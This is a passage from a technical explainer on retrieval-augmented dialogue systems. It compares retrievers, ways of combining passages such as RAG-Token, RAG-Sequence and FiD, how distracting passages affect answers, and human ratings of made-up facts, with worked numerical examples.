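(w₁y₁ + … + w_m y_m) · d

The parts of the conversation that match the passage therefore count most. In an example with invented numbers, the Elvis conversation has the vectors (3, 0) for songs and (0, 3) for travel. A passage about "Heartbreak Hotel" has the vector (1, 0), and a vague one about music and tourism in Memphis has (0.6, 0.6).

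| Passage | Score with the average of the two vectors | Score with the Poly-encoder |
|---|---|---|
| "Heartbreak Hotel" | 1.5 | 2.86 |
| Music and tourism in Memphis | 1.8 | 1.8 |

Searching with a single average vector puts the vague passage first because it matches everything slightly, while the Poly-encoder puts the passage that answers the question first.

The final score was a weighted average of the Poly-encoder and DPR scores, and the improvement was modest. Knowledge F1 rose from 26.0 to 26.5 on seen topics and from 22.7 to 24.4 on unseen ones. A version that started from DPR's weights reached 27.4 and 24.7. A re-ranker can only reorder the passages the first search found, so it can't help when the right one isn't among them.

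### The generator's own encoder as retriever

BART also contains an encoder, which turns its input into vectors before the other half of the network writes the reply. If that encoder could do the searching, a dialogue system wouldn't need a separate retriever. Shuster and colleagues built such a system and compared the vectors of individual tokens in the conversation with those of tokens in the passages. They tested it on three collections of different sizes:

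| Collection | Knowledge F1 with DPR | Knowledge F1 with BART's encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Opening paragraphs of articles on the dataset's topics (about 3,000 documents) | 28.3 | 28.5 |
| Opening paragraphs of all articles (11 million documents) | 27.9 | 22.9 |
| All of Wikipedia (21 million documents) | 26.0 | 17.7 |

On the smallest collection, the generator's encoder worked as well as DPR, but on all of Wikipedia it gave the same Knowledge F1 as BART without retrieval. The researchers suspect that similarities between tokens become noisier as the collection grows, and that the encoder can't distinguish the passage containing the relevant sentence from the many others in the same article. Each added passage may happen to score higher than the right one, much as an associative memory fails when it holds too many facts. DPR also got worse as the collection grew, but much more slowly, probably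 because it was trained to distinguish right passages from similar wrong ones.

### Writing a search query

People using a search engine work out what they want to know and type a few words, rather than pasting in a whole conversation. A model can imitate this indirectly by drafting a reply and using it as the query for another search. Shuster and colleagues tried this and raised Knowledge F1 from 26.0 to 26.9 on seen topics. The risk is that a draft naming a Beatles song would make the next search retrieve passages about the Beatles.

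Komeili, Shuster and Weston (2022), in *Internet-Augmented Dialogue Generation*, trained a separate model to write the search query. For training data they collected 9,633 conversations in which the wizard could use an internet search engine. The apprentice played a character with a particular interest, such as a tennis fan whose favourite player is Rafael Nadal. Wizards searched before about 85% of their messages, typing an average of 1.19 queries each time. From more than 42,000 of these searches in the training conversations, the model learned to produce the query a person would type, given the conversation so far.

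In the Elvis conversation, such a model takes the whole exchange as input, from the remark that Elvis is the king of rock and roll to the question about a favourite among "his songs". To write a useful query, such as "Elvis Presley most popular songs", it must replace "his" with the name and leave out the planned trip to Graceland. The retriever then searches for those five words alone, which should favour articles about songs like "Heartbreak Hotel" over articles about Graceland. The system puts the text it finds in front of the full conversation, and the generator writes the reply from both.

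If the model wrote only "most popular songs", the search could return results about anyone, including the Beatles. Komeili and colleagues found queries that lacked key terms among their system's failures. In one of the successes they selected, the system recommended a real pizza restaurant in Princeton with the correct address and phone number. A person can also read a written query to see why a search went wrong, but can't do this with a vector of 768 numbers.

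Written queries improved replies only when they went to a commercial search engine, which gave a perplexity of 17.7, compared with 18.7 for a model that didn't search. When the researchers searched their own index of 250 million web passages instead, perplexity was 19.0 with written queries and 18.8 with the whole conversation as the query. The comparison of the two queries isn't quite fair, because only the whole-conversation system used a retriever trained on dialogue. Still, the main advantage of a written query seems to be that it works with search engines, which companies have spent decades improving and which don't accept vectors.

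### Passages about the wrong entity

When someone asked who plays Thoros of Myr in *Game of Thrones*, DPR's top passage was about Pål Sverre Hagen, a Norwegian actor who played the explorer Thor Heyerdahl in a film. As in the "Love Me Do" example, the error was a plausible mix-up, since the passage was about an actor, but the wrong one. BM25 found a passage that named the right actor, Paul Kaye. Karpukhin and colleagues suggest that DPR may lack the capacity to represent rare phrases.

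Errors like this turned out to be common. Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers*, generated plain questions about 24 kinds of fact in Wikidata, with up to 1,000 questions for each. They checked how often one of the top 20 passages contained the answer:

| Question | DPR | BM25 |
|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of …? | 77.3% | 90.6% |
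| Who is … married to? | 35.6% | 89.7% |
| Where was … born? | 25.4% | 75.3% |
| Who is …'s child? | 19.2% | 85.0% |
| Average of all 24 kinds | 49.7% | 72.0% |

DPR did well on the most common entities but quickly got worse on rarer ones, while BM25 was much less sensitive to how common an entity was. When a name was rare, the passages DPR found often resembled it only in spelling. For the birthplace of Arve Furset, a Norwegian jazz musician, the top three passages were about Gard Agdi and Yrsa, two figures of Norse legend, and a sailor known as Arvid Noe. For a question about where the rock band Mason Proper began, DPR returned passages about George Mason and the history of Freemasonry. For the creator of the television series *Veep*, its top passage was about a comic-strip alien called Beep the Meep.

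The names were only part of the problem. After Sciavolino and colleagues trained DPR on other questions about birthplaces, its accuracy on these questions rose from 25.4% to 73.9%, although no word of the names in training occurred in the test. Training only the passage encoder raised it to 72.8%, compared with 45.4% for training only the question encoder. A plot of the vectors suggests that this is because passages giving people's birthplaces lay close together before the training, so a dot product could hardly separate one person from another. The problem of overlapping keys thus also occurs in the index.

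The training that raised the ranking of the wizard's sentence to 28.1% also changes only the query's encoder, not the passage vectors, so it may do little for rare people whose passages lie close together. The experiments on *Wizard of Wikipedia* wouldn't show this clearly, because most of its topics are things many people can chat about, such as Gouda cheese or Arnold Schwarzenegger.

Models also recall rare entities worst from their weights, so DPR is least reliable where a retrieved passage would help a dialogue model most. Training DPR on more kinds of question doesn't easily fix this, because the training on birthplaces lowered its accuracy on Google questions from 80.1% to 62.8%. The best compromise that Sciavolino and colleagues found combined a passage encoder trained on more varied questions with a separate question encoder for each kind of fact. It averaged 68.4%, still below BM25's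 72.0%.

Since the two methods fail on different questions, one could add their scores together. Karpukhin and colleagues tried this, and the combination scored 71.5% on SQuAD, better than either method alone, but did slightly worse than DPR alone on Google questions. In *Entity Retrieval for Answering Entity-Centric Questions*, Shavarani and Sarkar (2024) use the important entities in a question to identify documents, instead of comparing the question with passages. They report more accurate answers to questions about entities, with less computation. In a chat, such a method would first have to work out whom "his" refers to.

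### Articles about namesakes

Finding the right name isn't enough when several entities share it. *AmbigDocs* (Lee, Ye and Choi, 2024) used Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list the articles a name can refer to, to build 36,098 questions with more than one correct answer. One question asks in which state "Judge Day" was born. Wikipedia has articles on at least three judges of that name, from Alabama, Ohio and Rhode Island.

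If a question about Judge Day could refer to several judges, a good search would return a passage about each of them. In one test, the questions had 2.9 answers on average, but when the researchers retrieved five passages per question with a dense retriever other than DPR, only 1.2 of the five were among the passages they had marked as giving an answer. A user who asks about Judge Day may therefore get a confident answer about one judge and no hint that there are others. The missing judges are harder to notice with DPR because Karpukhin and colleagues removed disambiguation pages from its collection.

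Retrieving all the right passages creates a different risk, that the generator will treat two people as one. Two men called Grundy served in the United States Senate, Felix from 1829 to 1838 and Joseph from 1929 to 1930. Given passages about both, a small Llama 2 model merged them into a single Senator Grundy who served in 1929–1930 "and again" in 1829–1838. GPT-4 kept the two apart. But even when given only correct passages, it gave a complete answer, with every person matched to the right fact, to only about 38% of the questions. Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised this to 58%.

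Earlier messages in a conversation often settle which person the speakers mean. Searching for the name alone loses that context, and confusing two people can do real damage. In December 2025, a First Nation north of Halifax cancelled a concert by the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac after seeing a summary generated by Google's AI. MacIsaac said the summary falsely listed convictions for sexual assault and other offences, according to The Canadian Press' *AI-generated content wrongly accuses fiddler Ashley MacIsaac of being sex offender* (2025). Godin reports in *AI misinformation leads to ‘mistaken identity,’ concert cancellation for Cape Breton fiddler* that the information was about another person, from Newfoundland. MacIsaac sued Google for $1.5 million in February 2026 but dropped the case in July, according to *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit* (Powless,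 2026). These reports don't establish whether the search found a page about the wrong person or the model merged pages about two people.

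## How retrieved passages are combined into a reply

A retriever usually returns several passages, and the generator has to write one reply from them. This can fail even when the retriever has found the right passage, for instance if the reply mixes facts from two passages about different people. The designs researchers tried in dialogue systems in 2021 differ mainly in where they combine the passages.

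### Mixing whole replies or single tokens

Two of the designs come from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020), which also gave the approach its usual abbreviation, RAG. Both use DPR as the retriever and BART as the generator. For a conversation x, DPR returns a few passages, often five, and the system turns their scores into weights that add up to 1:

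w_z = e^score(x, z) / (the sum of e^score over all the retrieved passages)

A modest difference in score produces a large difference in weight. If there are two passages and their scores differ by 0.85, the higher-scoring one gets a weight of 0.7 and the other gets 0.3.

The generator then processes the conversation once with each passage. In RAG-Sequence, the probability of a reply y is

p(y | x) = Σ_z w_z ∏_i p(y_i | x, z, earlier tokens)

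The ∏ multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in the reply, given one passage, and the Σ adds up the weighted results over the passages. A reply scores well if some passage with a large weight makes the whole of it likely. RAG-Token has the same parts in the opposite order:

p(y | x) = ∏_i Σ_z w_z p(y_i | x, z, earlier tokens)

Here the system averages the passages' predictions at every token, so each token can come from a different passage.

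RAG-Token can weight the retrieved passages differently for each token, which is useful when a reply needs facts from several places. Lewis and colleagues had it write a clue for the quiz show *Jeopardy!* with Hemingway as the answer. One retrieved passage mentioned *A Farewell to Arms*, another mentioned *The Sun Also Rises*, and the clue named both. Each passage contributed most at the start of its own title, and after the first token the contributions evened out. The passages evidently served as cues, and BART, the model that generates RAG-Token's text, completed the titles from its own weights. When given just "The Sun" and no passage, BART still produced *The Sun Also Rises*.

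RAG-Token also makes it easier to search for a good reply, because it gives a single probability for each possible next token and so works with ordinary beam search. RAG-Sequence needs a separate beam search for each passage, and then the system scores every candidate reply with every passage. A faster version skips some of this scoring by assuming that a candidate has zero probability given any passage whose search didn't produce it.

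### How two people become one

In this example, with invented people and numbers, a cellist from Leeds and a drummer from Perth share a name, and the conversation is about the cellist. Passage A, about the cellist, has weight 0.7. Given this passage, the generator assigns a probability of 0.9 to Leeds but only 0.6 to the cello, because the passage is vague about the instrument. Passage B, about the drummer, has weight 0.3. Given this one, the generator assigns 0.9 to Perth and 0.95 to the drums. The only options are Leeds or Perth for the city and cello or drums for the instrument, and the two details are independent once the passage is fixed.

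RAG-Sequence gives the right description a probability of

0.7 × 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.380

RAG-Token first averages the probability of each detail over the passages. The probability of Leeds is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66, and the probability of the drums is 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.565. It then multiplies the two, so the probability of a drummer from Leeds is 0.66 × 0.565 = 0.373.

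| Reply | RAG-Sequence | RAG-Token |
|---|---|---|
| Cellist from Leeds (right) | 0.380 | 0.287 |
| Drummer from Leeds (blend) | 0.281 | 0.373 |
| Drummer from Perth (the namesake) | 0.285 | 0.192 |
| Cellist from Perth | 0.056 | 0.148 |

RAG-Token prefers a person who doesn't exist and whom neither passage describes. Retrieval can thus recreate the very mix-up it is meant to cure.

This happens because RAG-Token's weights stay at 0.7 and 0.3 for the whole reply. Once the reply contains "Leeds", passage A is far more likely to be the relevant one, since it contributes 0.63 of the 0.66 probability of "Leeds", or about 95%. Using 95% as A's weight for the second detail would raise the probability of the cello from 0.435 to 0.575. Multiplying 0.66 by 0.575 gives 0.380, the same as the RAG-Sequence result.

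In this example, RAG-Token would also give the right description a higher probability if passage A's weight were above about 0.82, so a better retriever reduces the problem. A real generator also takes the tokens it has already written as input, so "Leeds" in the reply might lower the probability it gives to the drums, even when it is using passage B. RAG-Sequence can describe the wrong person altogether, and here it would describe the drummer from Perth if A's weight fell below about 0.63. Still, human raters found more made-up facts in RAG-Token's replies than in RAG-Sequence's, which is consistent with the example.

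### Training the retriever through the reply

The weights are part of both formulas, and that is how the joint training described in the previous section reaches the retriever. For RAG-Sequence, each training step pushes a passage's score up or down in proportion to

(the passage's share of the human reply's probability) − w_z

Suppose the human reply in the example describes a cellist from Leeds. Passage A supplies 0.378 of the 0.380 probability, or 99.6%. This share exceeds A's weight of 0.7 by 0.296, so training raises A's score in proportion to that difference and lowers B's by the same amount. RAG-Token makes a similar comparison at every token. Training doesn't directly adjust the score of a passage that the retriever didn't return, however good the passage is.

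To measure the benefit of training the retriever, Lewis and colleagues froze it while training the rest of the model. On the Google questions, accuracy fell from 44.0% to 41.2% for RAG-Sequence and from 43.5% to 37.8% for RAG-Token. RAG-Token's fixed weights may leave it more exposed to poor passages, which would explain its larger drop, but the researchers didn't test this.

### Reading all the passages together

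Izacard and Grave (2020), in *Leveraging Passage Retrieval with Generative Models for Open Domain Question Answering*, proposed a third design, Fusion-in-Decoder or FiD. It makes separate use of the two halves of a model like BART. The encoder E processes each passage on its own, along with the question or conversation, and the decoder D, which writes the reply, then reads all the resulting vectors together:

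reply = D([E(x, z₁); E(x, z₂); … ; E(x, z_k)])

The semicolons mean that the system joins the lists of vectors end to end.

Encoding the passages separately reduces computation, because an encoder compares every token in its input with every other. Processing a hundred passages of 250 tokens as one text would take 625 million comparisons, while processing them one at a time would take 6.25 million. The order of the passages also has no effect on the output, as *Context Quality Matters in Training Fusion-in-Decoder for Extractive Open-Domain Question Answering* (2024) notes.

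The decoder can combine evidence in ways that a weighted average can't. For example, it could detect that three passages agree, or use the article titles to distinguish two musicians. But the formula doesn't require two details about a person to come from the same passage.

FiD answered 51.4% of the Google questions correctly, compared with 44.5% for RAG-Sequence. But it doesn't weight passages by the retriever's scores, so training it on replies can't adjust the retriever. This matters more in dialogue than in question answering, because the retriever, DPR, was trained to search with short questions.

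Shuster and colleagues therefore trained a retriever inside a RAG system and then moved it to FiD, a combination they call FiD-RAG. They compared it with FiD using an ordinary retriever, training both versions with 20 passages per conversation and testing them with five. On seen topics, Knowledge F1 rose from 22.5 with the ordinary retriever to 30.0 with the RAG-trained one. On unseen topics, it rose from 20.5 to 27.5. FiD's difficulty in dialogue therefore came largely from the passages it received.

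### Separate passages for each turn

Each turn of a conversation may need different passages. Shuster and colleagues devised four versions of RAG-Turn, which retrieves a set of passages for each turn, x₁ to x_T. All four keep the passage weights and can train the retriever.

Doc-Then-Turn averages over the passages within each turn and then over the turns, at every token:

p(next token) = (1/T) Σ_t Σ_z w_t,z p(next token | x_t, z, earlier tokens)

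Here w_t,z is the weight of passage z among those retrieved for turn t. Doc-Only keeps the turns apart and applies the RAG-Token formula to each one:

p(y | x_t) = ∏_i Σ_z w_t,z p(y_i | x_t, z, earlier tokens)

This version generates one candidate reply per turn, then rescores the candidates to choose one. The other two versions, Turn-Token and Turn-Sequence, pool the passages from all turns and apply the RAG-Token or RAG-Sequence formula to the pool, with the whole conversation as the input x.

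If applied literally, the method would process the last message about Elvis without his name. In practice, the researchers mostly ran the two searches described earlier, one on the last message and one on everything before it, and the second included his name. Treating the last three messages separately made little difference.

Choosing a version means trading relevant knowledge, measured by Knowledge F1, against resemblance to the human reply, measured by ordinary F1. With five passages on seen topics, RAG-Sequence scored 27.9 on Knowledge F1 and 21.5 on ordinary F1, while RAG-Token scored 26.0 and 22.5. Doc-Only scored higher than RAG-Token on both, with 26.8 and 23.1. Pooling the passages lowered RAG-Token's Knowledge F1 to 24.3 but left RAG-Sequence's almost unchanged at 27.8.

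### Why more passages can make a reply worse

Pooling gives the generator more passages to work from, and extra passages turn out to affect the designs very differently. Shuster and colleagues varied the number at test time and measured Knowledge F1 on seen topics:

| Passages | RAG-Sequence | RAG-Token | Doc-Then-Turn | Doc-Only | FiD-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.4 | 27.6 | 28.3 | 28.1 | 28.5 |
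| 5 | 27.9 | 26.0 | 27.7 | 26.8 | 27.7 |
| 25 | 27.8 | 24.5 | 26.8 | 24.8 | 21.2 |
| 50 | 27.8 | 23.9 | 26.4 | 23.7 | 18.0 |
| 100 | – | – | – | – | 15.9 |

On unseen topics, FiD-RAG scored highest with five passages, at 25.5. With a hundred, its score fell to 16.6, lower than the 17.7 BART scored with no passages.

The extra passages rarely contain the sentence the human speaker used. In the retrieval tests, going from one passage to five raised the chance of including it by only about 9 percentage points, so most of the added text was about something else. The extra text does little harm in RAG-Sequence, because lower-ranked passages have small weights and each can support only a separate, complete reply.

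RAG-Token uses the same kind of weights but applies them at every token. Suppose one passage has weight 0.4 and gives each of two specific tokens a probability of 0.9, while the other passages give them zero. RAG-Sequence counts the weight once, so the pair gets 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.32. RAG-Token counts it twice, so the pair gets (0.4 × 0.9)² = 0.13. Now suppose two vaguer tokens each get 0.7 from the other passages and 0.1 from the first. This pair gets 0.30 from RAG-Sequence and 0.21 from RAG-Token, so RAG-Token produces the vague wording. This would explain why its Knowledge F1 fell between 5 and 50 passages while its ordinary F1 hardly changed. The replies still resembled human ones but contained less of the relevant fact.

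FiD-RAG doesn't weight the passages, so the hundredth enters the decoder on the same terms as the first. It may also have suffered from being trained and tested with different numbers of passages. Izacard and Grave found that FiD, tested with a hundred passages, answered 37.8% of the Google questions correctly when it had trained with five and 46.5% when it had trained with a hundred. Briefly training the five-passage model further with a hundred passages raised its score to 45.0%. The FiD-RAG dialogue models had trained with far fewer than a hundred passages, and their perplexity also got worse, from 11.0 with five passages to 12.7 with a hundred.

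Some of the fall in Knowledge F1 may be harmless, since a reply based on a different but true fact also scores low. But Shuster and colleagues suspected that the models were making up more facts, and their human ratings supported this.

In question answering, going from 10 to 100 passages raised FiD's accuracy by 3.5% on the Google questions and by 6% on trivia questions. A factual question has one answer, which several passages may repeat, so further passages can add evidence for it. With a remark about Elvis, further passages mostly add alternatives, because there are many possible replies. But Lewis and colleagues found that RAG-Token's accuracy on questions peaked at ten passages, while RAG-Sequence's kept rising.

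### Passages in the prompt

Current systems usually put the passages in the prompt with the conversation, and a single network processes it all together. The retriever's scores may determine which passages are included and in what order, but the generator doesn't multiply its predictions by those scores. Instead, it uses attention to select what to draw on from the passages.

An attention component, or head, computes a query vector q from the current position. Each token j in the text so far has a key k_j and a value v_j, which are also vectors. Leaving out a scaling factor, the head's weights and output are

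a_j = e^(q · k_j) / Σ_i e^(q · k_i)

output = Σ_j a_j v_j

These weights add up to 1, like the passage weights in RAG, but they apply to tokens, and every head recalculates them each time the model writes a token. After "Leeds", the heads can therefore give more weight to the passage about the cellist, which RAG-Token's fixed weights don't allow.

They may also fail to do so, as when the model tested by Lee and colleagues merged two senators called Grundy despite having the passages in its prompt. Unlike in FiD, a passage's position also matters. *MUDDLE* (Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that models use evidence best near the start or end of a long input and worst in the middle.

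### Why copying is easier than recall

A model that recalls a song title from its weights has to pick it out from all the other facts stored there, many of which have overlapping keys. If a retrieved passage in the input contains the title, the model only has to find it among perhaps a few thousand tokens and copy it.

Some heads specialise in this. *DySCO* (2026) describes "retrieval heads", usually less than 5% of all heads, which attend to an earlier occurrence of the token that the model is about to write. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) gives the usual way of finding them:

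retrieval score = answer tokens that the head copies / all tokens in the answer

An attention head counts as copying a token if, while the model writes that token, the head attends most strongly to the same token in the relevant passage. A head that does this for only one token of a two-token title scores 0.5. The measure can miss heads that help a model paraphrase, which models often need to do in conversation.

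Even in the 2020 system, replies mostly followed the documents. Lewis and colleagues asked RAG about 82 positions, such as the president of Peru, whose holders had changed between the 2016 and 2018 copies of Wikipedia. RAG named 70% of the 2016 holders correctly when it used the 2016 copy. When the researchers switched to the 2018 copy and changed nothing else, it named 68% of the new holders and only 12% of the old ones.

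Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, tested how strong an intervention is needed to switch a model between copying and recall. They wrote sentences that gave a false answer to a question, such as one placing Elkhorn Ridge, which is in Antarctica, in the Americas. They also wrote irrelevant sentences that contained the same false answer, such as one about the Americas as a source of seeds for gardeners. They then averaged the model's internal vectors for each kind of sentence. The difference between the two averages gave a direction from copying towards recall.

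Subtracting 3 times this difference at the subject's name, the false answer or the last token was enough to make models copy from a vague context. Making them recall the true answer took 30 times the difference, worked only at the false answer and made the output much less fluent. Copying was easier in the sense that it took a smaller change and had milder side effects, but it didn't always succeed more often. In a Gemma model with 2 billion weights, recall succeeded on up to 66% of the questions in one test set and copying on only up to 34%. The prompt also included an instruction to copy an answer if the context contained one, and none of the three models had more than 2 billion weights.

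### Distracting passages

The attention that makes copying easy can also pick up text that has nothing to do with the answer. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) put different sentences before "The capital of Germany is" and recorded how the score of "Berlin" changed. An increase of 1 multiplies the odds of "Berlin" relative to a token with an unchanged score by about 2.7.

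| Text in front | Change in Berlin's score |
|---|---|
| Germany's capital city is Berlin. | +4.8 |
| The capital of France is Paris. | +1.8 |
| Calculator. | −0.2 |
| Computers are useful. | −1.1 |
| Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently. | −2.3 |
| The capital of Germany is Munich. | −2.6 |

The sentence about France helps, probably because it shows what kind of answer to give. The longer sentence about computers names no other capital, but it lowers Berlin's score almost as much as the false statement about Munich does.

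The researchers traced part of this loss to a small set of attention heads. Without the extra sentence, these heads attend mostly to the question. Adding the sentence draws some of their attention away from the question, because attention weights must add up to 1. The heads do carry words like "computers" forward, but they support "Berlin" less mainly because they take less from the question. Blocking about ten heads per model, roughly 1% of the total, from attending to the added text recovered 57% of the lost accuracy on average across four tasks, while keeping most of the benefit of useful context. The evidence for this mechanism comes from open models with at most 8 billion parameters.

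Passages that look relevant do more damage than random ones. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measured how distracting a passage without the answer is by telling a model to abstain if the passage doesn't answer the question:

distracting effect = 1 − p(the model abstains | question, passage)

A distracting passage can lower accuracy even when the model also has the right one. A Llama model with 70 billion weights was 81.1% accurate with the right passage alone, 80.1% with a weakly distracting passage added and 75.2% with a strongly distracting one. Across seven models, strongly distracting passages lowered accuracy by 6 to 11 points. In one case, the right passage connected Willie Nelson's "On the Road Again" with the film *Honeysuckle Rose*. The distracting passage described it as a misconception that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*,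 and a small Falcon model gave the second film as its answer.

Better search alone doesn't stop irrelevant passages from misleading the model. Amiraz and colleagues found that irrelevant passages near the top of the ranking were more distracting than those lower down, and that adding a re-ranker made the top ones even more distracting. An irrelevant passage that a good retriever ranks highly also tends to mislead the generator. In their tests, fine-tuning the 8-billion-weight Llama on sets full of distracting passages raised its accuracy on Google questions to 49.4%, compared with 46.9% after training on ordinary search results. Most of the gain came from questions where no passage contained the answer and the model had to rely on its weights.

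Recent commercial models are less affected by distractor documents, at least when those documents are chosen only for their topic. Luo and colleagues asked 270 questions about long documents and added four other documents of 10 to 40 pages each, either on a similar topic or picked at random.

| Model | Source document only | Four random documents added | Four similar documents added |
|---|---|---|---|
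| GPT-5 mini | 76.3% | 74.8% | 70.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 73.3% | 71.1% | 72.6% |
| Grok 4.3 | 74.4% | 70.7% | 68.2% |

Similar documents did more harm than random ones in two of the three models, but the differences are small for a test of 270 questions. The researchers report a statistically significant gap only for GPT-5 mini, after combining these results with those for two added documents. With four documents added, the three models had between 40 and 160 pages of irrelevant text in the prompt and lost at most about 6 points, whereas FiD-RAG lost most of its advantage over plain BART when given 25 passages of 100 words. The two tests measure different things, but for current models the number of passages seems to matter less than whether one of them appears to answer the question but doesn't.

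## How much retrieval reduced made-up facts in the 2021 dialogue experiments

Shuster and colleagues had researchers from their own laboratory rate 100 replies from each of nine systems in *Wizard of Wikipedia* conversations on unseen topics. All nine systems used BART to generate replies, and eight of them also used retrieval. The raters saw the conversation, the human wizard's reply and the gold knowledge. If a system had retrieved passages, they also saw the passage that shared the most words with its reply.

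The raters judged whether the reply made sense by itself and in the conversation (consistency), and whether it engaged them and made them want to continue (engagingness). They also judged whether it contained some correct, knowledgeable information, and whether some of it was factually incorrect or a mixture of ideas (hallucination). They could answer "unclear" to these last two questions. A reply that got Thierry Henry's nationality right and his birth year wrong would count as both knowledgeable and hallucinated.

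| System | Passages | Hallucination | 95% interval | Knowledgeable | Consistent | Engaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART alone | 0 | 68.2% | 59–77% | 34.1% | 81.8% | 85.5% |
| RAG-Sequence | 5 | 9.6% | 5–17% | 94.9% | 80.2% | 71.2% |
| RAG-Token | 5 | 17.0% | 11–26% | 93.2% | 85.3% | 77.4% |
| RAG-Token | 25 | 21.5% | 15–31% | 88.7% | 87.0% | 81.9% |
| RAG-Token with re-ranker | 5 | 20.9% | 14–30% | 97.7% | 89.3% | 77.9% |
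| Doc-Then-Turn | 5 | 15.6% | 10–24% | 94.3% | 74.6% | 73.0% |
| Doc-Only | 5 | 21.0% | 14–30% | 94.0% | 84.0% | 85.0% |
| FiD-RAG | 5 | 7.9% | 4–15% | 96.1% | 90.1% | 78.0% |
| FiD-RAG | 25 | 19.8% | 13–29% | 81.4% | 87.6% | 81.4% |

The intervals come from a standard formula (Wilson's) and assume 100 judgements per system. The actual numbers of judgements must have been slightly different, since 100 judgements can't produce 68.2%.

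### What "over 60%" means

Shuster and colleagues write that their best models reduced hallucinated responses by "over 60%". The largest fall was 60.3 percentage points, from 68.2% with BART to 7.9% with FiD-RAG and five passages. No other system achieved a fall of 60 points, although RAG-Sequence achieved 58.6. Relative to BART's rate, the reduction was 88% for FiD-RAG and 86% for RAG-Sequence. Even the worst retrieval system, RAG-Token with 25 passages, cut BART's rate by 68%.

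The phrase therefore probably refers to percentage points. A relative reduction of that size would leave about 27% of replies containing something false, more than three times the rate the raters found for FiD-RAG.

BART's rate of made-up facts without retrieval is less certain than the drop with retrieval. In *Contrastive Learning Reduces Hallucination in Conversations*, raters judged only 24% of BART's replies non-factual. The 2021 experiments used a stricter question, since one wrong detail was enough to count against a reply, but the two groups of raters may also have differed in how thoroughly they checked.

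### Which differences the sample supports

For two systems with hallucination rates p₁ and p₂ and n replies each, the approximate 95% margin on the difference is

margin = 1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

With n = 100, some of the comparisons come out as follows:

| Comparison | Difference in points | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| BART alone and RAG-Token with 25 passages | 46.7 | ±12.2 |
| FiD-RAG with 5 and with 25 passages | 11.9 | ±9.4 |
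| FiD-RAG and RAG-Token, 5 passages each | 9.1 | ±9.1 |
| RAG-Sequence and RAG-Token, 5 passages each | 7.4 | ±9.4 |
| RAG-Token with 5 and with 25 passages | 4.5 | ±10.9 |
| RAG-Sequence and FiD-RAG, 5 passages each | 1.7 | ±7.8 |

Sampling error can't explain the benefit of retrieval, but it could explain most of the differences between the retrieval systems. The ratings don't show that RAG-Token makes up more facts than RAG-Sequence, or that RAG-Token does worse with 25 passages than with five. They do support the finding that extra passages hurt FiD-RAG, whose replies also became less knowledgeable. Eight retrieval systems make 28 pairs, so one or two pairs would probably differ by more than their margin of error through luck alone. The FiD-RAG result is less likely to be luck because its Knowledge F1 fell too.

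The checking may have been biased in a way that a larger sample would not fix. The raters had a relevant passage beside many of the retrieval systems' replies, but none beside BART's. A reply that repeats a passage is easy to accept as true, even if the passage is out of date. The raters would also have been able to tell which replies came from BART, because those had no passage. Shuster and colleagues do not report how often the raters agreed.

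The main result held up in a second evaluation later that year. Adolphs, Shuster and colleagues (2021), in *Reason first, then respond*, asked expert raters the same four questions about the first 100 replies of the unseen test. The raters found hallucination in 64% of BART's replies and 16% of RAG-Token's, a relative fall of 75%, which matches the fall for RAG-Token with five passages in the earlier ratings. The two studies share authors and a dataset, so the second is not an independent check.

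Adolphs and colleagues also tested a two-step system called K2R, for "knowledge to response". A RAG-Token model first writes a sentence of relevant knowledge from the passages, and BART then turns that sentence into a reply. Raters found hallucination in 7% of K2R's replies, 9 points lower than for RAG-Token alone. This difference is about as large as its margin of error, so it is at best suggestive evidence that K2R hallucinates less.

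### Seen topics, unseen topics and larger generators

The human ratings cover only BART on unseen topics. For everything else, Shuster and colleagues relied on automatic scores, mainly Knowledge F1. On seen topics in the validation set, BART's Knowledge F1 was 17.7 without passages, 26.0 with RAG-Token, and 61.2 when the researchers gave it the gold knowledge directly.

By this measure, retrieval achieved only about a fifth of the gain that came from giving the model the right sentence. But the human wizards, who also had that sentence, scored only 35.9, so BART with the gold knowledge repeated far more of it than a person would. Retrieval raised the score nearly halfway from BART's to the wizards'. Ordinary F1 rose only from 21.0 to 22.5, so the added words came mostly from Wikipedia and did little to make the replies more like the wizards'.

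Shuster and colleagues also conclude that retrieval helps a model handle unseen topics, citing a 14% drop in Knowledge F1 from seen to unseen topics for BART and an 8% drop for RAG-Token with a re-ranker. Their results for T5, a Google model with 770 million weights, complicate this conclusion. The table gives Knowledge F1 on the two test sets and the increase in perplexity (lower is better) from seen to unseen topics.

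| Generator and retrieval | Seen | Unseen | Loss | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, none | 17.4 | 15.0 | 2.4 (14%) | 29% |
| BART, RAG-Token with re-ranker | 26.5 | 24.3 | 2.2 (8%) | 16% |
| BART, FiD-RAG | 29.6 | 27.8 | 1.8 (6%) | 14% |
| T5, none | 14.6 | 13.8 | 0.8 (5%) | 14% |
| T5, RAG-Token | 25.9 | 21.9 | 4.0 (15%) | 12% |
| T5, FiD-RAG | 27.8 | 26.1 | 1.7 (6%) | 14% |

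BART lost about as many points with retrieval as without it. Its percentage loss is smaller with retrieval mainly because the retrieval systems started from higher scores. T5 lost more with retrieval, and its perplexity rose by about the same percentage in all three versions, so only BART's perplexity clearly supports the claim.

The retrieval systems' higher scores are better evidence for retrieval than how much their scores dropped on topics absent from the training conversations. Every retrieval system in the table scored higher on these unseen topics than the same generator without retrieval did on seen ones. With BART as the generator, FiD-RAG raised Knowledge F1 by 70% on seen topics and by 85% on unseen ones.

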